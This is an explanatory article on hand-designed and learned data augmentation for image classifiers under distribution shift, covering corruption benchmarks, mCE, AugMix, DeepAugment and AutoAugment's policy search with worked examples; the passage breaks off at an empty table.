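# Learned and Hand-Designed Data Augmentation for Vision Classifiers under Distribution Shift

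## What is data augmentation, and how is robustness to distribution shift measured?

Data augmentation means training a model on altered copies of its training examples, where each copy keeps the original's label. For an image classifier, the alterations include flips, crops, rotations and colour changes. Researchers use augmentation to raise accuracy on ordinary test images and to improve robustness, which is much harder to measure. A robust classifier keeps most of its accuracy on images unlike the ones it trained on.

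An image classifier is a program, usually a deep neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from labelled examples. ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web, supplies about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 is far smaller, with 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and so suits cheap experiments. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower its average loss over the n training images:

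$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x is an image, y is its label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the network's answer gets further from the label. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this training method assumes later images come from the same distribution as the training images. A distribution shift occurs when that assumption fails.

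Augmentation trains the classifier on altered copies of images, alongside the originals or in their place. The hope is that the classifier becomes invariant, giving the same answer when a similar alteration appears at test time. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, gives the example that training with random rotations of up to 10° may not be enough for larger rotations. The label must also remain correct after the alteration. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AUGMIX*, illustrate how swapping the colours in a photograph of a bird can turn it into a bird of another class, so the classifier trains on a false label.

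### Why familiar test images hide fragility

Researchers usually test a classifier on held-out images from the same source as its training data. Its accuracy on these images, called clean accuracy, can hide how poorly it performs on altered ones. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that ImageNet models of the time had an error rate of 22% on the usual test set and 64% on the same images with noise, blur, artificial weather and similar damage.

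Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that classifiers lack robustness because nothing in ordinary training favors it. Learning any pattern that correlates with the label lowers the loss, whether or not a person would count that pattern as part of the object. They cite an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in which the position of one pixel encodes the label. A model can do well on this dataset by locating the pixel, but it does badly once the pixel is removed.

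Real photographs contain subtler shortcuts. Yin and colleagues filtered ImageNet pictures until only simple globs of colour remained, and models trained and tested on those globs got over 30% right, where guessing would give 0.1%. Models reached 50% when the pictures were filtered to leave only fine detail that is nearly invisible to a person. A test set from the same source contains the same patterns as the training set, so clean accuracy doesn't show whether a classifier depends on them. Fog or a different camera may break the patterns and lower the accuracy of a classifier that does.

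### Operations, magnitudes and policies

An operation is a single transformation of an image, such as rotation, and its magnitude is its strength, such as the angle of rotation. A policy is the rule that decides which operations to apply to an image, how often, and at what magnitude. For example, a policy might rotate half of all images by an angle between −15° and 15°, then raise the contrast of one image in five by a set amount. A photograph labelled "goldfinch" may then appear upright in one pass through the training data and tilted, with higher contrast, in the next, while its label stays the same.

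Policies differ in where they come from, and three questions sort them.

| | Who sets the rule? | What signal tunes it? | When does it stop changing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed pipeline | A person | Human judgement, perhaps with some trial runs | Before training |
| Searched policy | An optimisation procedure, within limits that people set | Usually accuracy on held-out images | Before the final training run |
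| Adaptive policy | A procedure that runs during training | The classifier's current behaviour, or the individual image | When training ends |

Searched and adaptive policies together go by the name learned augmentation.

AugMix, proposed by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, is a hand-designed pipeline. It draws operations, magnitudes and mixing weights at random for each image, but people chose the distributions, and training never changes them. AutoAugment is a searched policy, found by an algorithm that looks for combinations of operations that produce an accurate classifier. Its designers tuned it for clean accuracy, as Yin and colleagues stress, so any robustness it brings is a by-product. Adversarial training is adaptive. It repeatedly computes the small change to an image's pixels that most raises the current classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the changed image. *The Many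 Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a form of adaptive data augmentation.

Most of these "learned" methods are only partly learned. People wrote the operations, and the algorithm chooses among them and sets their frequency and strength. Adversarial training is an exception, since it computes its changes pixel by pixel. RandAugment is a borderline case between hand-designed and searched augmentation. It draws operations at random from a fixed list and leaves two numbers to tune, the count of operations per image and one magnitude for all of them.

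### Corruptions, natural shifts and adversarial perturbations

A synthetic corruption is a software edit that degrades an existing image, such as added noise or artificial fog. A natural shift is already present in the data when people collect it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses "natural shift" only for test sets of unmodified images.

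An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone computes in order to make a particular classifier fail. Because it modifies an existing image, Taori and colleagues file it under synthetic shifts, but it raises a different question from fog or blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, express the contrast as an average against a minimum:

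$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\,P(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

$$\text{adversarial robustness} = \min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

In the first line, c is a corruption from some set, and the score is the classifier's average accuracy over that set. In the second, δ is the worst perturbation within a small budget b. A corruption such as fog is the same for every classifier, whereas an attacker tailors δ to the classifier under attack, so a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

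The standard tests for synthetic corruption are ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by running the ordinary test images through 15 corruptions at five severities each, 75 versions in all. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

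The severity levels range from barely visible to bad enough to ruin the image. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption within a level. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud.

Tests for natural shift need new images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2 by repeating the original collection procedure to gather 10,000 new photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the model that had been best on the old images dropped from 83% to 72%. How much of that drop is real is disputed. *The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, cites a later estimate of 3.6% after a correction for statistical bias in how the set was assembled. The same paper introduced ImageNet-R, which holds 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50,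 a standard network, has an error rate of 63.9% on these, compared with 7.9% on ordinary images of the same classes. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with experts from the relevant fields to assemble ten datasets with shifts between, for example, hospitals, wildlife cameras, regions or years. Six are image datasets, and the rest contain text, code or molecules.

### Mean corruption error

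Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would let the hardest dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing by the errors of a reference model. Write E(c, s) for a classifier's error on corruption c at severity s, and E_ref(c, s) for the reference model's error on the same images. With K corruptions, the mean corruption error is:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{100}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E(c,s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{\text{ref}}(c,s)}$$

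Suppose there are only two corruptions. Averaged over the severities, a classifier gets 40% of images wrong on the first and 30% on the second, while the reference model gets 80% and 40% wrong. The ratios are 40/80 = 0.50 and 30/40 = 0.75, which average 0.625, so the mCE is 62.5. A lower mCE is better, and the reference model scores 100.

If the reference is a better model, with errors of 50% and 40%, the same classifier's ratios become 0.80 and 0.75, and its mCE rises to 77.5. Published papers differ in this choice. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and remarked that "any baseline will do". Yin and colleagues divided by the errors of their own baseline, which they trained without the augmentation under study. The AugMix paper uses AlexNet for ImageNet-C but reports plain error on CIFAR-10-C. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?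 (2024)* does not divide by a reference and reports mean accuracy over 19 corruptions instead of the usual 15.

The mCE of 64 that Yin and colleagues report for AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C and the 68.4 that the AugMix paper reports for AugMix on ImageNet-C can't be used to rank the two methods, because the datasets, denominators and corruptions all differ. The list of 15 corruptions that Yin and colleagues used has speckle noise and Gaussian blur where the standard list has Gaussian noise and frost.

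Two papers can report different mCEs for the same architecture even when both measure it relative to AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich report 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50, while the AugMix paper reports 80.6 for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error of 23.9%. An apparent gain of four points between papers could therefore be due entirely to this discrepancy, so it is safer to compare a method with the baseline in the same paper.

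Because mCE averages ratios, a large increase in error on one corruption can also cancel modest improvements on many others. When Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with added Gaussian noise, its average error on corrupted images fell by about a quarter, from 22.7% to 17.1%, but its mCE fell only from 100 to 98. Fog accounts for much of the discrepancy, because noise training raised the error on fog from 10% to 28%, a ratio of 2.8. An mCE near 100 can therefore mean either that an augmentation had no effect or that large gains on some corruptions were offset by large losses on others.

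A classifier that improves on all images will also improve on corrupted ones, so a lower mCE does not by itself show greater robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which compares how much corruption raises error above the clean level. ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's, even though its ordinary mCE is far better.

Taori and colleagues have a counterpart for natural shifts. They imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still the more accurate on shifted images, but the first loses less. Their measure, effective robustness, is

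$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

where β is the shifted accuracy that one would predict from clean accuracy alone, on the evidence of many models trained without any special attention to robustness. A positive ρ means that a model beats this prediction. It need not mean that the model is useful, because a technique can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both kinds of image. Taori and colleagues accordingly also report the plain change in shifted accuracy that a technique brings about.

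### Overlap between training and test

All of these scores lose their meaning when training and test overlap, meaning that a training operation is the same as a test corruption or looks like one. ImageNet-C is meant to measure how classifiers handle corruptions they have not seen. If a policy includes contrast changes, a good score on the contrast corruption reflects training on that kind of change, which may not help with other corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not generalise to other blurs. They discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions and ask researchers who do it to say so. For tuning, they supply four separate corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

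In practice, researchers delete operations that overlap with the test corruptions from the augmentation policy, but they don't all delete the same ones. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast from AutoAugment. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a patch of the image), and marked the reduced version with an asterisk. "AutoAugment" therefore refers to different policies in the two papers' results. Hendrycks and colleagues also altered a rival method that adds Gaussian noise to patches of an image, substituting uniform noise because Gaussian noise is among the test corruptions. However, uniform noise still resembles the noise used in the test, and deleting or swapping operations by name doesn't remove that kind of resemblance.

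## How do researchers design augmentation by hand for robustness?

Researchers train most image classifiers with random left-right flips and crops. These operations prepare a classifier for objects that face the other way or appear elsewhere in the image, but not for noise, blur or bad weather. Even the protection against changes in position is incomplete. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on shifted images remained highly sensitive to a shift of a single pixel.

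Designers who know which distortion to expect, such as blur or noise, can make a classifier more robust to it by training on images with that distortion. They usually don't know, so it matters whether training on one distortion also protects against others.

### Training on one distortion at a time

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, tested this with several kinds of blur. They took VGG-16, already trained on mostly sharp ImageNet photographs, and trained it for three more passes through the data on various mixtures of sharp and blurred images. Defocus blur averages each pixel with its neighbours inside a disk, motion blur averages along a straight line, and camera shake averages along a random curved path. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the right class is among the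 network's five best guesses.

| Test images | Original network | Sharp + moderate defocus | Sharp + four strengths of defocus | Strong defocus only | Sharp + camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Strong defocus | 61.0 | 66.9 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 73.2 | 80.8 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 81.1 | 80.7 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

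This work found mixed results on whether training on one blur protects against another, though later papers, including the AugMix paper, cite it as evidence that such training can fail. Mixing defocused images into training raised accuracy on camera shake by up to 12 points, and training on camera shake helped with every blur in the table. But defocus training slightly lowered accuracy on horizontal motion (bottom row). Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest this is because defocus blur, a disk, removes fine detail in all directions, while horizontal motion blur, a line, removes it in only one. They recommended training on a diverse set of blurs unless one knows the blur in advance. Designers also keep unaltered images in the mix because, without them, accuracy on sharp images can collapse. It fell to 16% in the "strong defocus only" column.

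In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort images into 16 broad classes such as dog, car and chair, with each network trained on one kind of distortion. The networks beat human observers on the distortions they had trained on, but rarely did well on others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount within fixed bounds to every pixel. Training on uniform noise also failed to prepare a network for salt-and-pepper noise, although the two look much alike to a person.

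Geirhos and colleagues then trained one network on every distortion except uniform noise and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Each did well on all eight distortions it had seen. On the omitted noise, the networks scored only about 11 to 14%, compared with 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that augmentation with distortions may not be enough to make networks robust to unseen ones.

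AugMix attributes the failure on unseen noise to memorisation, arguing that a network that repeatedly sees the same few distortions learns the peculiarities of each. It proposes making the alterations too varied for the network to memorise. The earlier result doesn't rule this out. Geirhos and colleagues varied the strength of each distortion but applied only one type to an image at a time, so their networks never saw the much larger range of images that combined operations produce. But their result also doesn't show that combining operations would have fixed the failure.

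### Noise, hidden patches and mixed images

The simplest designs start from a guess about what will go wrong at test time. Gaussian noise augmentation adds an independent random number to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

This is suited to cases where the expected errors are small and independent from pixel to pixel, such as camera sensor noise in poor light. It can reduce accuracy under other kinds of shift, as it did on fog in the experiment by Yin and colleagues.

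Cutout prepares a classifier for occlusion by blanking out a square in training images. Part of an object may be hidden at test time, so the classifier should learn to use the whole picture and not one telling detail. The main setting is the size of the square. Lewy and Mańdziuk (2021), in *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, report that clean accuracy rises with the size up to a point, then falls as the square removes too much. They also stress that the square's centre can land near the border, leaving part of the square outside the image. The hidden area then varies from image to image, and Cutout needs this variation to work well.

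Patch Gaussian combines the two. It picks a patch as Cutout does, but adds Gaussian noise there instead of blanking it out. If the mask P is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

$$\tilde{x} = x + P \odot \varepsilon$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The designer expects pixel noise at test time but wants the classifier to keep using the fine detail that noise over the whole image would drown. According to Lewy and Mańdziuk, the motive was that Cutout raises clean accuracy without improving robustness, while Gaussian noise improves robustness and lowers clean accuracy. The inventors of Patch Gaussian checked whether simply using both methods would do as well. They tried Cutout followed by noise, and also Cutout or noise alone on half of the training batches. Patch Gaussian had the lowest error on corrupted images while keeping clean accuracy high.

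Mixup and CutMix combine two training images, x₁ and x₂, and combine their labels as well:

$$\tilde{x} = B \odot x_1 + (1 - B) \odot x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda) y_2$$

B is a grid the size of the image that sets how much of each pixel comes from x₁. In Mixup every entry of B equals λ, so one picture shows faintly through the other. If x₁ shows a cat, x₂ shows a dog and λ is 0.7, the new label is 70% cat and 30% dog. In CutMix, B is 0 inside a rectangle and 1 elsewhere, so a piece of the dog picture covers part of the cat picture. Here λ is the fraction of the image that still shows the cat picture. Both methods extend the definition of augmentation, since the altered image doesn't keep its original label.

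CutMix, like Cutout, anticipates occlusion, but it fills the hidden area with useful content. Mixup assumes that a classifier's output should change gradually as one image fades into another, and doesn't anticipate a particular shift. Most of the early evidence for Mixup concerns clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments that Lewy and Mańdziuk reproduce, Mixup cut test error from 5.5% to 4.3% when images were paired at random, but only to 5.0% when similar images were paired.

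Augmentation that improves accuracy on clean images does not always improve it on corrupted ones. In the AugMix paper's tests on CIFAR-10-C, Mixup lowered the average error compared with standard training, while Cutout and CutMix raised it slightly. This is consistent with their design, since both cover a block of the training image and none of the 15 corruptions hides a large block.

### Changing texture and adding structure

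Stylized-ImageNet is based on the hypothesis that classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture, such as a cat's fur, and fail when texture changes but shape doesn't. A style transfer network creates its images by repainting photographs in the style of chosen artworks. A cat repainted in thick brushstrokes keeps its outline and label but loses the texture of its fur, so a classifier trained on such images has to rely more on shape.

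Texture helps classifiers recognise ordinary photographs, so removing it makes them less accurate on those photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that style transfer raised ResNet-50's error on ordinary photographs by one percentage point. The strength of the style transfer also affects robustness. In the AugMix paper, giving the photograph's content and the artwork's style equal weight, instead of putting all the weight on style, lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) by 0.6.

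DeepAugment, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, also alters images with a neural network, but damages the network first. The paper uses two image-to-image networks: EDSR, which sharpens low-resolution images, and CAE, which compresses and reconstructs images. Normally, either network would return an image close to the original. DeepAugment zeroes, negates or transposes some of the network's weights and disturbs the signal as it passes through randomly chosen layers. The output still shows the same object, but with strange colours, smears and textures that people would be unlikely to write as separate operations.

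In the pseudocode in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), the program has a 5% chance before each image of reloading the clean weights and damaging them afresh, so a given set of damaged weights serves about 20 images on average. The program saves one distorted copy of the dataset from EDSR and another from CAE, and the classifier then trains on both copies together with the clean images. DeepAugment counts as hand-designed even though it uses neural networks, because people chose the kinds of damage and the classifier's behaviour never influences them. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the approach also works with untrained image-to-image networks whose architecture they sampled at random. The method is based on the expectation that textures and local patterns will change in ways nobody can list in advance, while the object remains recognisable.

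PixMix, which Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues proposed in 2022, blends the training image with pictures that have intricate structure but show no object, such as fractals. Over a random number of rounds, it adds or multiplies in either one of these pictures or an altered copy of the training image. Unlike Mixup, it keeps the original label, since a fractal belongs to none of the classes. Fractals contain edges and repeating shapes at many scales, which random noise lacks. PixMix therefore suits a designer who expects structured clutter over the object, such as frost or snow.

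### How AugMix alters an image

AugMix uses only simple operations such as rotation, translation and posterising, which reduces the number of brightness levels. Its variety comes from the way it combines them. Applying many operations in a row would also give variety, but a long sequence soon degrades the picture until the object is hard to recognise. AugMix keeps its sequences short and blends their results. By default it works as follows:

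1. Make three copies of the image and pass each through its own chain of one, two or three random operations. Draw the strength of each operation at random as well.
2. Draw three weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃, that add up to 1, and average the three results with these weights.
3. Draw a number m between 0 and 1, and blend this average with the original image, giving the original a weight of m.

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$$

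The three weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to split a whole into random shares, and m comes from a Beta distribution, the equivalent for splitting a whole in two. At the default α = 1, every possible split is equally likely, so on average the original image contributes half of the final image and each chain contributes a sixth.

Suppose the first chain rotates a photograph of a goldfinch by 10°. The second shifts it sideways and then posterises it. The third solarises it, which inverts the brightest pixels, and then rotates and shifts it. The chain weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and m is 0.4. The chains share the remaining 0.6:

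| Part of the blend | Calculation | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| First chain | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Second chain | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Third chain | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.12 |

If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the original and 160, 80 and 120 in the outputs of the three chains, its final brightness is 40 + 48 + 14.4 + 14.4 = 116.8. The final image shows the goldfinch clearly, with fainter rotated and shifted copies laid over it.

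The design relies on the hope that a classifier which gives steady answers across many mild, mixed alterations will also be steady under alterations it has never seen, so it doesn't require guessing which corruption will occur. The exact settings seem to matter little, since mCE on ImageNet-C did not change substantially when Hendrycks and colleagues varied settings such as the number and length of the chains.

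### The consistency loss

AugMix also changes what the classifier trains to do. For every image the algorithm makes two different AugMix versions, and the classifier predicts class probabilities for all three pictures. Call these predictions p₀ for the original and p₁ and p₂ for the altered versions. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p_0; p_1; p_2)$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for a wrong answer, and it involves only the original image. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. The number λ (unrelated to the λ in Mixup) sets how heavily disagreement counts. To compute the divergence, one averages the predictions and measures how far each lies from the average:

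$$M = \frac{p_0 + p_1 + p_2}{3}, \qquad \text{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\Big(\text{KL}[p_0\|M] + \text{KL}[p_1\|M] + \text{KL}[p_2\|M]\Big)$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a prediction p is the sum of p_k ln(p_k / M_k) over the classes k.

Take a classifier with two classes, goldfinch and robin. It gives (0.9, 0.1) for the original, (0.8, 0.2) for the first altered version and (0.4, 0.6) for the second. The average M is (0.7, 0.3). For the original, the distance is

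$$\text{KL}[p_0\|M] = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.116$$

The same calculation gives 0.026 for the first altered version and 0.192 for the second, which contributes most because the model's prediction for it favours robin. The divergence is a third of the total, or about 0.111. If the bird is a goldfinch, the ordinary loss on the original is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. With λ = 1, the full loss is about 0.217, and more than half of it comes from disagreement between the predictions. If all three predictions had been (0.9, 0.1), the divergence would have been zero.

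The second term would also be zero if all three predictions were (0.1, 0.9), which is wrong every time. The loss needs both terms because the second rewards agreement and only the first supplies the correct answer. Hendrycks and colleagues report that comparing the original image with one altered version performed worse than comparing it with two, and that adding more brought only marginal gains.

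Results credited to AugMix often come from both its altered images and its added consistency loss. A researcher can use either part alone, by training on AugMix images with the ordinary loss or by applying the consistency loss to images altered by another method. Only the images are augmentation in the strict sense, since the loss changes the training objective. The AugMix paper tested both options on CIFAR-10-C, and each part lowered the error. When a table compares complete AugMix with a method that uses only the ordinary loss, the gap reflects both parts and can't show that AugMix makes better images.

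### Should altered images stay close to the original?

Designers who want variety tend to use strong alterations, but AugMix mixes the original image back in. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, suggest why this might help. They propose a test for existing pipelines rather than a new pipeline. The test measures the pixel distance between each altered image and its original, then checks what fraction of the altered images lies very close.

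If training covers a small region around each original image, the classifier learns to have low loss throughout that region. Yoo and Yoon use a linear approximation of the network to show that small changes to the image correspond to small changes to the network's parameters. Low loss around the images therefore implies a "flat minimum", a setting of the parameters where small changes barely affect the loss. Flatness gives a tighter upper limit on the error under a shift. This limit does not predict the actual error, and it includes a term for the difference between training and test data that augmentation does not change.

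Their experiments support the basic idea better than its details. On small CIFAR images, DeepAugment and StyleAug, a method that randomises an image's style, produced almost no images close to the originals. Neither lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C, which was 30.5% without these augmentations, 31.9% with DeepAugment and 30.5% with StyleAug. AugMix, which produced many close images, lowered it to 15.2%. On ImageNet, DeepAugment did produce close images, and it cut the error on corrupted images from 69.4% to 56.7%.

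Yoo and Yoon go further and claim that more close images bring larger gains, but their own results contradict this. PixMix produced far fewer close images than AugMix on CIFAR-100, yet it did better on the corrupted versions of both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, AugMix had about as many close images as DeepAugment but left the error almost unchanged, at 69.3%. The ImageNet result is weak evidence against AugMix itself, since it comes from a single run of a small network trained briefly, and the AugMix paper found a clear gain with a larger network and longer training.

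The theory also suggests which methods to combine, again with mixed results. Yoo and Yoon predicted that AugMix would fill the gap that DeepAugment leaves near the original image on CIFAR. Adding AugMix cut DeepAugment's error on CIFAR-100-C from 62.3% to 43.5%, but AugMix alone had a slightly lower error of 42.6%. They expected little from combining DeepAugment with StyleAug, since both leave the same gap, but the pair had an error of 53.5%, compared with 62.3% for DeepAugment alone and 70.9% for StyleAug alone. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment has worked better on ImageNet. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues report that the pair lowered mCE on ImageNet-C by more than 23 points and beat either method alone on ImageNet-R.

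## How does a search algorithm find an augmentation policy?

A person who designs an augmentation pipeline by hand has to guess which operations will help, how strong to make them and how often to use them. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) instead trains thousands of small networks, each under a different policy, and keeps the policies whose networks do best on held-out images. A program trained by reinforcement learning proposes the policies, receives a score for each and gradually shifts towards the kind that score well.

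*A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (Yang, Sinnott and colleagues, 2022) divides every automated augmentation method into a search space (the policies it can propose), a search algorithm (how it picks the next policy) and an evaluation function (how it scores a policy). AutoAugment needed so much compute because of its evaluation step, and later methods saved time mostly by shortening that step.

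### The search space

An AutoAugment policy contains five sub-policies, each a pair of operations in a fixed order. Each operation has a magnitude and a probability of being applied. During training, the program picks one sub-policy at random for each image.

The list has 16 operations. Fourteen come from a standard Python image library: horizontal and vertical shears and translations, rotation, and nine changes to colour, contrast or sharpness. The other two are Cutout and SamplePairing, which blends in a second training image without changing the label. People set a range for each operation, such as 30° either way for rotation, and divided it into ten magnitudes. The probability can take 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

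One operation therefore has 16 × 10 × 11 = 1,760 possible settings, and a sub-policy has 1,760², or about 3.1 million. A full policy contains ten operations, so the number of policies is

$$(16 \times 10 \times 11)^{10} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{32}$$

An operation with probability 0 does nothing, so the space also includes policies with fewer than ten working operations. For robustness, the contents of the list of operations matter more than its size. The list has no noise, and it offers blur only at the low end of the sharpness range. It also has no artificial weather, so the search can't find a policy that trains a classifier on fog.

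### One sub-policy applied to one image

Cubuk and colleagues illustrate the method with a policy they found for SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. One sub-policy applies ShearX with probability 0.9 and magnitude 7, then Invert with probability 0.8. ShearX slants the picture sideways, and Invert turns light pixels dark and dark pixels light.

Take a photograph of a white 7 on a dark door, 32 pixels high. The largest shear in the range is 0.3, so magnitude 7 comes to a little over 0.2, meaning that each row of pixels slides about a fifth of a pixel further than the row above it. From top to bottom, that adds up to a slant of about seven pixels. Invert has no magnitude. The program decides separately whether to apply each operation, so the photograph can come out in four ways:

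| Result | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted dark 7 on a light door | 0.9 × 0.8 | 72% |
| Slanted white 7 on a dark door | 0.9 × 0.2 | 18% |
| Upright dark 7 on a light door | 0.1 × 0.8 | 8% |
| Unchanged photograph | 0.1 × 0.2 | 2% |

The label is "7" in every case. On the next pass through the data, the program draws a sub-policy again, so the same photograph may undergo entirely different transformations.

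### How the controller learns from a reward

A small recurrent neural network, the controller, proposes the policies. A recurrent network works in steps and feeds each result into the next step. Here it makes 30 choices in a row, namely the type, magnitude and probability of each of the ten operations. At each step it assigns a probability to every option and then samples one. The search repeats this loop:

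1. The controller samples a policy.
2. A small "child" network trains from scratch on images altered by that policy.
3. The child classifies held-out images that nobody has altered. Its accuracy is the reward, R.
4. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization adjusts the controller so that policies with high rewards become more likely.

For CIFAR-10, each child was a Wide-ResNet-40-2, a fairly small network, trained for 120 passes over only 4,000 of the 50,000 images. Each image received only one sub-policy per pass, and Cubuk and colleagues found that a child needed more than 80 to 100 passes to benefit fully from all five sub-policies.

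Ordinary training follows the gradient of a loss, but the child's accuracy has no usable gradient with respect to the controller's choices. The controller therefore compares each reward with b, a running average of earlier rewards, and raises the probability of the choices that led to an above-average reward.

Suppose the running average is 80% and a new policy brings its child to 84%, so R − b = 0.04. One of the 30 choices was Rotate, at a step where the controller gave all 16 operations the same probability, p = 1/16 = 6.25%. The controller gets these probabilities from a raw score z for each operation. A simple update with step size η changes the scores as follows:

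$$\Delta z_{\text{Rotate}} = \eta\,(R-b)(1-p), \qquad \Delta z_{\text{other}} = -\eta\,(R-b)\,p$$

With η = 4, a value chosen large to make the change visible, the score for Rotate rises by 0.15 and the other 15 scores fall by 0.01. The probability of Rotate rises from 6.25% to 7.26%, and each of the others drops to 6.18%. The running average gives its old value a weight of 0.95, so it becomes 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 84 = 80.2%. If the next policy with Rotate in that position reaches only 79%, the difference from the average is negative and the probability of Rotate falls.

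The real update adjusts the controller's weights, which determine the scores, and Proximal Policy Optimization limits how far one update can move the probabilities. All 30 choices share a single reward, so a useless operation in a good policy is reinforced as much as a useful one, and only many trials can separate them. Cubuk and colleagues sampled about 15,000 policies for each dataset.

After the search, AutoAugment joined the five best policies into one with 25 sub-policies and trained the final classifier with it. A larger set gives more variety, and in the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy improved up to about 20 sub-policies.

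This reward doesn't measure performance under distribution shift, because the held-out images come from the same source as the training images. Two policies that lead to the same clean accuracy receive the same reward, even if one of the trained networks fails completely on foggy images.

Cubuk and colleagues tested their best CIFAR-10 network on a second test set, which Recht and colleagues had collected in 2018 to imitate the original. The network's error was 4.4%, which is 2.9 percentage points higher than on the original test set. Recht and colleagues had tested a network with the same architecture, trained without AutoAugment, and its error was 7.7%, which is 4.6 points higher than on the original. The shift between the test sets is mild, and this is a single comparison made after the search had finished.

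### What the search chose

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs, the search favoured colour operations. The most common were Equalize and AutoContrast, which both spread out the brightness levels, along with Color and Brightness. Shears were rare in good policies, and Invert almost never appeared. Some choices in the published policy still reflect chance, such as its three uses of Invert, two with probability 0.1 and one with probability 0, which has no effect. The policy also moves the image sideways or up and down in six of its 25 sub-policies.

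For SVHN, the search selected Invert, Equalize, shears and rotation. Fourteen of the 25 sub-policies contain a shear, and twelve contain Invert. Cubuk and colleagues find this plausible, since house numbers often appear slanted in photographs, and a digit's contrast with its background matters more than its colour. On ImageNet, the search again selected mostly colour operations, along with frequent rotation.

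The search often chooses brightness on CIFAR-10, and brightness is also one of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The full policy therefore overlaps with that benchmark, even though the search had no access to it.

SVHN also shows how badly a fixed operation can fit a dataset. Cubuk and colleagues trained networks on a reduced version of 1,000 images. The table gives their error rates on clean test images, with the full dataset for comparison.

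| Training data and network | Standard training | With Cutout | With the searched policy |
|---|---|---|---|
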